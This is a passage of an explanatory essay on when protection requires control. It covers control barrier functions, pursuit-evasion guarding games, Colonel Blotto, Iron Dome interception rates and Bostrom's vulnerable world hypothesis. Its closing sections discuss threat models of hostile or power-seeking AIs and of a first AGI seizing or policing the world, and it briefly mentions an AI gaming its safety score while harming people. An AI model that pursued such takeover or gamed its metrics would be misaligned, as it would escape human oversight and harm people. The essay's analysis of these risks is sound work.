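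Waiting for an error and then correcting it can never hold a cow's temperature perfectly constant, which is why this method has been called inferior. But the cow only needs a temperature that doesn't kill it, and there is some room between a normal temperature and a fatal one. With enough room, a guardian can correct an error while it is still small. How much room is enough depends on how quickly errors grow and how strongly the guardian can correct them.

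### Staying inside a safe set

Mathematicians who study this problem measure the margin of safety with a function h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It might be the distance to a cliff or the number of days' food left in a besieged city. The state can't leave the set without h passing through zero. The guardian therefore succeeds if it can make sure that

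dh/dt ≥ 0 whenever h = 0,

which means that the margin never shrinks at the moment when there is none left. The idea goes back to the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo, who proved in 1942 that a well-behaved system stays in a set exactly when its motion at every point of the boundary is inwards or along the edge. If there are disturbances, the guardian must have a response at each of those points that works against all of them.

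Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary of the set. Elsewhere in the set the state can move freely, and the guardian need not influence it or even watch it closely. This makes precise the earlier claim that a garrison can control *whether* a city falls while determining almost nothing else about it.

By the time the state reaches the boundary of the safe set, it may be too late to stop it from crossing. A cart rolling quickly one centimetre from a cliff has not gone over, but no brake can stop it in time. So although "not over the cliff" describes safety, a guardian can't keep the cart within that set from every state in it.

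The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin used the name *viability kernel* for the set of all states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. If there are disturbances, the guardian needs a stricter version that includes only the states from which it can keep the system within those limits whatever disturbances occur. A state outside the kernel can look safe for a while. For example, a city with strong walls but only three days' food, besieged by an army that nobody can drive away, is outside the kernel even though no one has been hurt yet. The largest region from which the system never leaves the good set plays the same part in the work of Virgo and colleagues, but they take the agent's behaviour as given instead of asking what it could do.

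### A cart, a cliff and the wind

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a cliff at 4 m/s. Its brake can slow it by 3 m/s², and the wind may push it towards the edge with up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, the cart slows by only 2 m/s². It then travels

v²/2a = 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m

before it stops, so braking must start at least 4 m from the edge. In still air, 2.7 m would be enough. At twice the speed, the worst case would require 16 m. The kernel consists of all the states in which the distance to the cliff is at least v²/4.

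The driver only has to know the strongest push the wind might give the cart and brake early enough for it. She has no control over the wind and doesn't need to know how hard it is blowing. She also doesn't control exactly where the cart stops, since that depends on the wind.

Whether she brakes early enough also depends on how quickly she notices the cliff. If she notices it half a second late and the wind is at its worst, the cart covers about 2.1 m and speeds up to 4.5 m/s before she touches the brake. It then needs another 5.1 m to stop, so the delay increases the distance she needs from 4 m to about 7.2 m.

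Braking as hard as possible at the last possible moment is safe in theory, but nobody would want to ride in the cart. Engineers often use a gentler rule called a *control barrier function*, which requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) is zero when there is no margin left and increases with the margin. If α(h) is 0.5h, for example, a guardian with a margin of 10 m may lose it at up to 5 m/s, but one with 2 m left may lose only 1 m/s. The margin can keep shrinking, but ever more slowly, and it never gets to zero.

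The cart's margin should be the distance it would have left after stopping, h = d − v²/4, where d is its current distance to the cliff edge. Using d alone doesn't work because the brake changes the cart's speed and only affects its position later. With α(h) = 0.5h and the cart moving at 4 m/s, the rule requires no braking at 16 m from the cliff, at least 2 m/s² at 8 m, and the full 3 m/s² at 4 m.

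An engineer can run this rule as a filter on somebody else's commands. The filter passes on any command that satisfies the condition and changes the others only as much as it has to. A driver who knows nothing about cliffs could then steer the cart freely without going over one. This protection is attractive because the guardian intervenes more as the danger gets closer and otherwise leaves the charge alone.

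None of this works if the wind can push harder than the brake. Suppose the wind can accelerate the cart steadily at 3.5 m/s². Even if the cart starts at rest with the brake fully on, the wind accelerates it towards the cliff at 0.5 m/s², and it goes over a cliff 100 m away in 20 seconds. If the cliff were further away, the driver would have more time but no permanent safety, so the kernel is empty. Better forecasts and quicker reactions won't change that. The driver needs a stronger brake, a fence or a sheltered road.

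A strong gust is less serious if it is short. If the wind blows at 5 m/s² for one second and then drops for good, the driver can stop safely by braking 11 m from the edge, even though the gust was much stronger than the brake. So the bound on the disturbance can limit its total push instead of its peak.

To keep one variable within limits, a guardian needs enough control over it to overcome the worst disturbance, information that arrives early enough to act on, and a bound on how bad the disturbance can be. Extra distance can make up for late information, and a stronger brake can make up for a shorter distance, but nothing can make up for a brake that is weaker than a steady wind. The guardian doesn't need to control everything that affects the cart, so "control all relevant outcomes" is a reasonable requirement here only if the one relevant outcome is whether the cart goes over.

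### When nobody knows how hard the wind can blow

If the driver doesn't know the strongest possible wind, she can still calculate that 4 m is enough for winds of up to 1 m/s². But she can't promise that the wind will stay below that, so she can't guarantee that 4 m will be enough. The same is true of any stopping distance, because a strong enough wind would make it too short.

She can use probabilities instead. If only one crossing in a thousand meets a wind above her limit, she will go over the cliff at most once in a thousand crossings on average. That is good protection if protection means reducing risk, but not if it means guaranteeing safety. Even with a low failure rate, the chance of at least one fall grows with the number of crossings. She also has to estimate that rate, and ten years of wind records are little help in estimating the worst gust in a thousand years. They are even less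 help against an enemy who can choose when and where to strike.

She can also rely less on the figure. At 2 m/s, the cart needs only 1 m to stop against the wind she planned for, so the same 4 m leaves much more room if the wind is stronger. A fence works against any wind too weak to break it. Neither the lower speed nor the fence guarantees safety, but both protect against some winds she didn't anticipate.

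The same choice between bounds and probabilities comes up in AI. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Much of the existing work tests particular models in particular conditions, which gives little assurance about how they will behave in others. A control engineer would instead write down how the system changes, what disturbs it and what it is supposed to do, and work out what a controller can achieve. *Robust* control does this for disturbances with a known bound. For systems as unpredictable as language models, Perrier sees more promise in *stochastic* control, which models the uncertainty and aims for a high probability of safety rather than a guarantee.

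Perrier illustrates the approach with a deliberately simple model of training. Each update changes an AI's parameters, which affect a safety measure such as a toxicity score. Both the updates and the score include random noise. The controller chooses updates that keep the score close to a target. This is a fair illustration of the method, but it depends mostly on two assumptions, that the noise follows a bell curve and that the designer already knows how the parameters affect the score. In the cart example, this is like having already measured the wind and tested the brake. We don't have the equivalent knowledge for a very capable AI at large in the world, though it is what we would most like to know.

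A good controller can also regulate the wrong variable. An AI could keep its toxicity score at the target while harming people in ways the score doesn't measure, just as a cart could stop well short of the cliff but on a railway line. Control theory helps a guardian stay within a safe set, but someone first has to decide which states belong in that set.

Even so, the dispute between Landry and the commenter would be easier to settle in these terms. A defender of Landry's theory would have to identify one variable that human survival depends on and show that something will push it harder or for longer than the ASI can push back.

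## What do soldiers defending a city have to control?

Soldiers have a harder job than the driver near the cliff because raiders, unlike the wind, can watch the defence and change their plans. The commenter who brought soldiers into the debate with Landry assumed they can succeed anyway. Mathematicians have worked out when guards can succeed, starting with one guard and one raider on open ground.

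### One guard and one raider

The American mathematician Rufus Isaacs posed the problem of guarding a target in his book *Differential Games* (1965). An attacker wants to reach the target, and a defender wants to catch him first. Both can turn instantly and always know where the other is, and in Isaacs's version they move at the same speed.

The perpendicular bisector is the line that crosses the straight line between the two players at right angles, halfway along. The attacker is closer than the defender to every point on his side of the bisector, and those are the only points he can reach first. The defender therefore wins if the whole target lies on the defender's side.

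Suppose a round city of radius 1 is centered at the origin of a map, and the attacker starts at (4, 0), three units east of the city's edge. If the defender starts at (−1, 0), on the western edge, the bisector (the line of points equally far from both) is x = 1.5. The whole city lies west of that line, so he can hold it even though he starts on the side farthest from the attacker. If he starts at (−3, 0), the bisector is x = 0.5, which cuts through the city. The attacker is then 3 units from the eastern edge and the defender is 4, so the attacker gets in. If the defender starts at (−2, 0), they reach the eastern edge at the same time.

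Suppose the attacker doesn't run straight at the city but runs north to look for a way round. The defender at (−1, 0) can run north too, staying at the mirror image of the attacker's position in the line x = 1.5. They are equally fast, so he can always keep up, and the attacker can't cross the line without running into him. The defender doesn't need to know where the attacker will go next or why he wants the city.

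According to Venkatesan and Sinha's *The Target Guarding Problem Revisited*, the attacker and the defender both do best to head for the point on the bisector nearest the target. In this example, that point is (1.5, 0), half a unit outside the city. If the attacker heads anywhere else, the defender can catch him further from the city, but the attacker may get in if the defender strays from his own best course.

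The defender directly controls only his own movement. If he starts from a good enough position, he can control whether the attacker enters the city, but not what the attacker does on the other side of the line. The defender succeeds even if the attacker burns every farm east of x = 1.5.

The defender also has to be able to move freely through the city. *Optimal Strategies for Guarding a Compact and Convex Target Set* (Lee and Bakolas, 2021) assumes that he can. If the defender at (−1, 0) had to run around the edge instead, he would cover about 3.14 units to reach the eastern side, and the attacker would get there first.

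Lee and Bakolas also deal with an attacker who is slower than the defender. The points he can reach first then form a disc around him instead of half the map, and the defender wins if no part of the target lies in the disc. If γ is the attacker's speed divided by the defender's, and A and D are their positions, the disc has its centre at

(A − γ²D)/(1 − γ²)

and its radius is γ|A − D|/(1 − γ²). For a defender at (−3, 0) who is twice as fast as the attacker, the centre is at x = 6.33 and the radius is 4.67. The disc reaches only as far west as x = 1.67, so he can now hold the city from a position where he lost it before. In fact he could start from anywhere up to (−5, 0).

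Here too, the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's route in advance. *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (2025) describes a strategy that combines chasing the attacker with staying between the attacker and the target. It guarantees a capture inside the disc or very close to its edge, whatever the attacker does.

If the attacker is faster, the defender's position is much worse. Venkatesan and Sinha show that a faster attacker can run up close to the defender, slip round him, and reach any point except the one where the defender is standing. The defender's only good plan is to get to the target first and wait there. That may protect a target as small as a well, but one man can't protect a whole city this way.

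### More raiders

*Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (Shishika, Paulos and Kumar, 2019) studies a game in which a team of defenders guards the edge of a target and a team of intruders tries to get as many of its members across as possible. The defenders can't leave the edge, but they outnumber the intruders and are at least as fast. Everyone can see everyone else. A defender who catches an intruder drops out of the game, so each defender can stop only one.

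The simplest plan is to treat the battle as a set of duels. The commander works out which intruders each defender could beat alone, then pairs them off to win as many duels as possible. But this plan makes no use of teamwork. An intruder between two defenders may be able to reach the edge before either one by running away from him. If the two close in from both sides, running away from one brings the intruder closer to the other. This pincer movement can catch an intruder neither could catch alone.

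Teamwork can't make up for defenders who are too far away. Intruders threaten a stretch of the edge between two defenders if they can reach its middle before either defender. Defenders outside the stretch will arrive too late to help, so if five intruders threaten it and only three defenders stand inside it, at least two intruders will get through. Shishika and colleagues add up these shortfalls over separate stretches to find how many intruders are sure to get in. For certain starting positions, they prove that the defenders can stop all the rest.

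A garrison needs enough people near every place where raiders might strike. This is very demanding on open ground, where raiders might strike anywhere.

### Walls and gates

A wall helps partly by slowing raiders down. The attacker who beat the guard at (−3, 0) reached the city one unit of time ahead of him. If the attacker needs two units of time to climb a wall, the guard will get inside first, as long as somebody has opened the western gate for him.

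A high enough wall also reduces the number of routes that the garrison must watch. An open city with a radius of 500 m has an edge about 3.1 km long, and raiders can cross it anywhere. If the city has an intact wall with ten gates, each 4 m wide, the garrison has to hold only 40 m in strength, and a few sentries can watch the rest for ladders and tunnels. The wall works even when no one knows where the raiders are, much as earplugs work against any noise.

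A wall with no gates would be even easier to defend, but farmers have to get to their fields and merchants have to bring in grain. The citizens accept the risk of each gate because they want more than safety from raiders.

Ten gates are a bigger risk than they may seem. Suppose that on any night, the guards at each gate are awake and sober with probability 0.99, independently of the other gates. The probability that all ten gates are secure is then

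0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90,

so on about one night in ten, at least one gate is there for the taking. Raiders who know nothing about the guards, and can attack only one gate, will pick a bad one about one time in a hundred. Raiders with a spy in the taverns can get in on one night in ten. If they can also wait, they have about an even chance of finding an opening within a week, and a 95% chance within a month.

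To keep the whole city secure on 99% of nights, the guards at each gate would have to be reliable on 99.9% of them. It may be easier to build a citadel in the middle with a single gate. If the guards at every gate, including the citadel's, are reliable on 99% of nights, both lines of defence fail together on only about one night in a thousand. This assumes that everyone can get inside the citadel in time and that the two lines fail independently, which they wouldn't if both sets of guards got drunk at the same festival.

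Landry's word "all" has some force here, since a garrison that holds nine gates out of ten still leaves the city open to raiders, who need only one. But the soldiers can list all ten gates and post guards at each, which nobody can do for everything that will ever matter to the citizens.

### Dividing the garrison

The chance that a gate holds also depends on how many raiders turn up there. *Colonel Blotto* games, which the French mathematician Émile Borel first analysed in 1921, model this. Two commanders divide limited forces between several places without seeing each other's plans, and whoever sends more to a place wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys these games, including a version in which the defender has to win every place and the attacker only one.

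Suppose a garrison of X soldiers defends n gates against Y raiders. If both sides play as well as possible, the city holds with probability

1 − nY/2X

when X is at least nY, and X/2nY when it is smaller. The garrison does exactly as well as if it had one gate to defend against n times as many raiders.

When 100 raiders attack a city with ten gates, 100 soldiers hold it only 5% of the time. A thousand soldiers hold it half the time, and holding it 90% of the time takes 5,000. If the city had one gate, 500 soldiers would be enough for 90%, so bricking up the other nine would reduce the number needed by 4,500.

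A garrison of 1,000 soldiers can't reliably stop 100 raiders, even though it could put 100 soldiers at every gate, because in this version of the game the sizes of the forces are only averages. If the raiders could never bring more than 100 men, that defense would always work, since ties go to the defender. Facing 5,000 soldiers, the raiders do best to stay at home four nights out of five and come on the fifth with about 500 men, all at one gate that they pick at random. The garrison should also vary its total strength unpredictably, but always divide it equally among the gates. As with the wind and the cart, a firm limit on the worst attack helps a guardian a great deal.

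Although extra gates can make a city harder to defend, extra roads can help keep it supplied. Paarporn and Marden also discuss a defender who only has to keep one path open, such as a supply road. Suppose three roads lead to the city, each with four bridges, and each bridge stays open with probability 0.9. Any one road is then open about 66% of the time, but at least one of the three is open about 96% of the time.

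### Letting most of the rockets fall

Iron Dome, the Israeli system for shooting down short-range rockets, fires only at rockets headed for places the military has decided to protect. Its radar tracks each rocket, and a computer predicts where it will land. Captain Eytan Buchman, an Israeli military spokesman, told Pontz in *Is Iron Dome a Failure?* that trying to intercept every rocket would be unrealistic. Over a few days, militants in Gaza had fired 86 rockets and Iron Dome had shot down eight, or 9%. We can't tell much about how well the system works from that figure without knowing how many of the other rockets were heading for a town.

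In May 2021, militants in Gaza fired more than 4,000 rockets in eleven days, and between 20% and 33% fell short of Israel, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. About 1,500 approached populated areas, and Iron Dome reportedly shot down 1,428 of them, or 95%. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome*, some 60 to 70 rockets hit populated areas. Janes, a defence publisher, reported at least ten civilian deaths from rockets that got through.

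Ignoring harmless rockets saves interceptors for the dangerous ones. Reuters' *Israel's Iron Dome* quotes an expert as saying that each launcher can fire its full load of 20 interceptors in about ten seconds. Janes reported that during the 2021 fighting, Hamas and Islamic Jihad seemed to be trying to overwhelm the defences by firing more than a hundred rockets at one area in a short time. If all of those rockets had threatened a town, stopping them would have emptied at least five launchers.

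How much selection helps depends on how accurately the attackers aim. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* reports that 24% of the rockets that arrived over Israel in 2014 threatened populated areas, compared with 40% in a shorter campaign in 2022.

People disagree about how well Iron Dome works, partly because they count different things. Israeli officials gave a success rate of 90% for May 2021, but Janes points out that this covers only the rockets Iron Dome fired at. Rockets heading for unprotected areas don't count as failures, however much damage they do. The official rate also depends on the military's estimates of how many rockets threatened towns and how many hit them. Some researchers suspect that Israel overstated the threats and understated the hits in a 2012 campaign, which would make the true rate for that campaign lower than the official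 one.

Even with fairly large errors of this kind, the 2021 interception rate would still be high. If only 750 rockets had threatened populated areas, half the official number, and 130 had hit them, about twice the official number, Iron Dome would still have stopped 620 out of 750, or 83%. For a family in one of those towns, that is a large reduction in risk, though far from a guarantee of safety.

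Since October 2023, the rate has been harder to check. FDD's *Israel Not Publishing Iron Dome Performance Data* (2023) noted early in the war that Israel had stopped releasing the number of rockets it shot down, which it had released in earlier wars. JNS's *Steinitz* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Yuval Steinitz, the chairman of Rafael, which makes Iron Dome, said the system had faced 40,000 rockets and missiles from Gaza and Lebanon and stopped close to 99% of them. He has an obvious interest in a high figure. In October 2026, *100 אלף מטרות הותקפו, 31,000 שיגורים לישראל* (הכהן, 2026) reported the Israeli military's own total of 31,000 launches at Israel in three years of war. The two totals may count different things, but neither shows how many rockets threatened or hit a town, so the 99% remains a manufacturer's claim.

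Iron Dome intercepts rockets, so even a perfect version would not protect people from a ground attack. When Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, it fired several thousand rockets, and Reuters gives a reported interception rate of about 90%. But gunmen also broke through the border fence on foot and in vehicles. The attackers killed about 1,200 people that day, most of them in the ground attack.

Israel uses other interceptors against most ballistic missiles from Iran. During the war that began in February 2026, Lappin's *Despite cluster challenge Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* reported a military figure that Israel's air defences as a whole had intercepted 92% of more than 400 missiles. At that rate, roughly 30 got through, each with a much bigger warhead than a typical rocket from Gaza.

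### What the soldiers leave alone

The soldiers don't have to control the city's trade or the raiders' motives, though they need to know something about those motives if they hope to deter or bribe the raiders.

The weather can affect whether the raiders get in. Fog hides them from the sentries, and a hard frost can let them cross a river that would otherwise stop them. The soldiers can't prevent either, but they can put more men on the walls when it's foggy and break the ice when the river freezes. So a guardian doesn't have to control everything that matters to a defence, as long as it notices the rest and responds in time.

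Soldiers may keep out every raider and still fail to save the city. When Athens went to war with Sparta in 431 BC, the Athenians brought the people of the countryside inside the city's walls, which the Spartans could not take. The next year, plague broke out and killed a large part of the population, and the crowding inside the walls probably made it worse. Later in the war, the Spartans destroyed the Athenian fleet and cut off the grain that came by sea. Athens surrendered in 404 BC with its walls still standing, because its people were starving.

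Treason can defeat a garrison even when the walls hold. The Crusaders besieged Antioch for more than seven months before entering it in June 1098. An officer who commanded one of the towers had made a deal with them, and he let them climb in at night. The defenders had failed to count him among the threats.

When people say that soldiers protect a city, they usually mean against outside raiders of a certain strength. The soldiers can control the outcome of such raids. They don't control everything that could destroy the city, and the Athenians would not have said that they did.

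The city also has to survive the other classes of threat, which combine in the same way as the gates. If ten kinds of disaster could each destroy the city, and its people have a 99% chance of surviving each one over the next century, they have only about a 90% chance of surviving them all. But the soldiers don't have to deal with all ten. Officials can store grain, doctors can isolate the sick and magistrates can watch the officers, and each group needs to control only a small part of the city's life. This works because each group can guard a few places, such as a granary, a harbour or a gate, and it would be much harder if any citizen could destroy the city from his own kitchen.

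## When does protecting something require controlling almost everything?

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

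Bostrom imagines a world in which people can make nuclear weapons from common materials such as glass and batteries. A government that learned this early could ban research in nuclear physics, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery, and physicists at home would wonder about the ban until some of them worked out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries but would never find them all. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Even in his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and give up glass and electricity, while police raid homes and may execute anyone who owns forbidden materials.

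Soldiers can protect a city from raiders without any of this, because they have several advantages that easy nuclear weapons would take away.

### What the soldiers have in their favour

Few bands of raiders are strong enough to threaten a city. If anyone can attack, the number of attackers depends only on how many people want to. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, the rest would still destroy eight cities. If a single success could kill everyone, a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000 would require each plotter's chance of getting past the police to be no more than about one in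 800,000.

Raids also require horses, food and men who may not come back, so a garrison can deter raiders or wear them down. When attacks take few resources, attackers can keep trying after they fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is about 63%.

A guardian has to control almost everything when it can't tell a threat from ordinary activity. Sentries can usually see raiders coming, and the players in the guarding games always knew where everyone was. But someone making a bomb out of household objects looks like someone mending a lamp, so a guardian who wants to prevent the bomb has to watch everyone who mends a lamp or stop people from mending lamps.

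A guardian can act late if harm builds up slowly. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, in which emissions could devastate civilisation. Even there, governments could punish polluters afterwards instead of stopping each one in the act, and it wouldn't matter much if a few escaped. But punishment comes too late after a plague that kills billions, so the guardian has to step in while people are still preparing an attack. The earlier it steps in, the more people it has to consider who would never have attacked anyone.

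A city wall forces raiders towards a few gates. Similarly, anyone who wants a nuclear bomb has to get plutonium or enriched uranium, so governments can guard those materials and leave most of physics unguarded. Bostrom suggests that governments could create a similar chokepoint in biology by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

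Finally, soldiers usually know roughly how raiders fight. But an opponent who adapts can look for the one route the guardian has left open, as the raiders with a spy in the taverns did, or invent one nobody had thought of.

A guardian can cope without some of these advantages if it keeps others. Airports deal with millions of strangers, any of whom might be hiding a weapon, but they all have to walk through a few checkpoints, so the staff don't need to know what passengers do at home. The guardian's task becomes close to unlimited when there are many hidden attackers, one successful attack is enough, and no checkpoint catches them all.

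### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when the stakes are high, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population,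 or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He then considers what could protect the world if it were true. Giving up technological development would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, which he thinks would be a catastrophe in itself.

Making people less destructive would do little to reduce the risk. Suppose all 8,000 would-be destroyers get a new weapon, and nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation. It could take anywhere from one to 10,000, and the number is as likely to be between one and ten as between 1,000 and 10,000. The chance of devastation is then about 98%. Halving the number of destroyers only lowers it to about 90%, because 4,000 would still be enough in most cases. Bostrom similarly makes a rough estimate that halving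 their number might reduce this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

That leaves policing and government. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. An AI interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer to explain or send the police. He calculated that monitoring the whole world at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

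Policing individuals doesn't help when governments are the danger. If a new technology let whichever country struck first destroy its enemy and survive, each might attack for fear that the other would. And if one person could start a plague that killed billions, any country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else. Bostrom thinks that in such cases the world would need global governance strong enough to make states comply.

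He admits that these powers could protect a despot from rebellion, and that if followers of a bad ideology captured a world government, they might never let anyone try something better. A world police force, like the garrison that might mutiny, is worth having only if it removes more danger than it adds.

Other critics doubt that the world is so vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making easy mass destruction more likely, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points to history, including a long record of deaths in conflict that shows no obvious trend despite new weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure how easy it is to attack. For example, an irresistible weapon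 might kill very few people if its targets surrendered at once. History is good evidence that most inventions aren't black balls, which Bostrom accepts. It is weaker evidence that none are left to draw, because a civilisation that had drawn one might not have survived to study the record.

A better reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion is that he asks for a *general* ability to survive black balls, including ones nobody has thought of, which is close to the guarantee reading of protection. He accepts that narrower measures, such as controlling who can make DNA, would partly protect against particular dangers. Someone who wants to reduce risk can start with those, and they require much less control.

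### Watching everyone and stopping a few

Even the Panopticon's officers, who would watch almost everything, wouldn't control almost everything. They would only need to stop people from preparing mass destruction, so people could still trade, marry and quarrel as they liked. Bostrom points out that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

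In Ashby's terms, such a guardian needs a lot of information but few responses. Plots may differ in many ways, but the police can stop nearly all of them by arresting the plotters.

Watching so many people would lead to mistakes. If the AI wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 each year, it would flag 8 million people, or a thousand for each of the 8,000 real plotters. Most of them might only have to answer a question. But Bostrom thinks that if easily made nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 in all. That would be a terrible injustice, but it would affect only one person in 10,000, while the surveillance would cover everyone.

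A guardian also has to be able to act on what it sees. Bostrom worries that a reliable system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, which would give the guardian the power to intervene almost anywhere, though it would rarely do so. He concedes that even a system on standby could make oppression more likely.

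Even a guardian that only watches may unintentionally change how people behave. Bostrom notes that people who think everything they say is on record may become more guarded and conventional.

### More soldiers on both sides

Bostrom's argument is most worrying if attackers keep their advantage however much defenders spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of some cyberattacks, growing investment favors attackers at first and defenders later.

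Suppose a city has ten gates, each with room for 1,000 raiders to attack at once. The defenders have cover, so the raiders lose two men for every defender they kill. The defenders don't know where the raiders will attack, so they divide themselves equally among the gates.

With 1,000 men on each side, each gate has 100 defenders. The raiders all attack one gate, lose 200 men and get 800 inside. With 3,000 on each side, the raiders attack three gates at full strength, lose 600 men at each and get 1,200 inside. But with 5,000 on each side, each gate has 500 defenders, which is enough to stop 1,000 raiders, and nobody gets in. In the Colonel Blotto game, by contrast, doubling both armies changed nothing, because any number of raiders could attack the same gate.

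Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to flaws in software. Attackers want to find flaws that the defenders don't know about and so haven't fixed. If a program has N flaws, and attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, then the expected number that only the attackers know is

A × (1 − D/N).

For a program with 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know |
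|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | About 1 |

Better tools for finding flaws should therefore help attackers until each side finds about half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the table suggests. In 2019, people could still find flaws that automated tools missed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation could help either side in the short term.

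The tools have improved a lot since then, but even defenders who are past the turning point may not be safe. When each side finds 90 flaws out of 100, attackers still have nine that the defenders missed, and one may be enough. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, and that a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it, though in practice many people are slow to install repairs.

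With missiles, there may be no turning point. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, ten interceptors facing ten missiles will let one through on average, and 1,000 facing 1,000 will let through 100. To let through only one of the 1,000 on average, the defenders need three interceptors for every missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fill the air around it with enough interceptors to stop everything, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think swarms of defensive drones might manage it, because drones can hover, coordinate, and each take on several attackers in turn.

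If both sides keep investing more, then, defenders eventually gain the advantage, provided they can cover every route and a fully covered route is safe. A garrison defending ten gates meets both conditions. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, every person would be a possible route of attack, so covering every route would mean watching everyone. The Panopticon would do this, extending the garrison's strategy of manning every gate to eight billion people.

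Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work. Under their model, defenders against such attacks would have the advantage if vaccines or clean air could protect nearly everyone from nearly every disease, and attackers would have it if each new disease needed its own defence.

### Guarding people against other AIs

An AI that guarded people against hostile AIs would face opponents that adapt and might be able to hide, copy themselves and attack with few resources. Even so, an argument from game theory suggests that it might only have to keep up with them rather than control them all.

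In some board games, an extra move can never hurt. The second player in such a game can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that something similar might apply to the future. Suppose people start with most of the world's resources, and their AIs are as capable as anyone else's. Their AIs can do whatever a hostile AI does to gain influence, so people should keep roughly the share they started with. This is the *strategy-stealing assumption*. If it holds, a guardian can protect people's share of the future without stopping its rivals from pursuing theirs.

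*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists reasons the assumption might not hold. One is that engineers may find it easier to build AIs for goals that are easy to check, such as making money, than for goals like helping people live well. Another is that Jessica Taylor's formal argument for the assumption applies only to games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In the real world, an AI can threaten to destroy things that both sides value, and the threat works best for the side that cares less about losing them.

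The assumption may also fail because some values depend on people surviving long enough to decide what they want done with their resources. A hostile AI whose only goal is to build machines doesn't need breathable air or safe food. A guardian with 99% of the world's resources could match every factory its rival built and still lose everyone it was guarding if the other 1% was enough to make one deadly disease. The guardian would have to prevent that attack or make people able to survive it, because copying it wouldn't protect them.

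The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also worries that even if engineers can build AIs that want what people want, those AIs may compete poorly in the long run with "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. A guardian that uses some of its resources to make people happy has fewer left to compete with.

If keeping up isn't enough, the guardian may have to stop others from building dangerous AIs. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world with more and more self-improving artificial general intelligences (AGIs), roughly AIs as capable as people at most things. It expresses the hope that whoever controls the first ones will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more and use their own AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible.

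*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* quotes a comment that such a guardian might take control of the world forever, or might only prevent any other AGI from doing so for the foreseeable future, which could be much easier. The second kind of guardian has to control only one outcome, much as the garrison only has to keep raiders out. It can do this by watching a few buildings if making an AGI takes an enormous data centre, but it has to watch everyone again if anyone can make one on a laptop.

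In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of a superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever used it, and that the focus on hostile AIs misses this. An AI that understands the world deeply enough to cure diseases may also be able to find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity. The danger is much the same whether a person or a machine follows the recipe.

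Nielsen's example of a person who might use an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to cause mass harm is a member of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders wanted to bring about the end of the world, and they had programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people and injured many more, but fell far short of their aim because they lacked the skill, which an ASI could supply.

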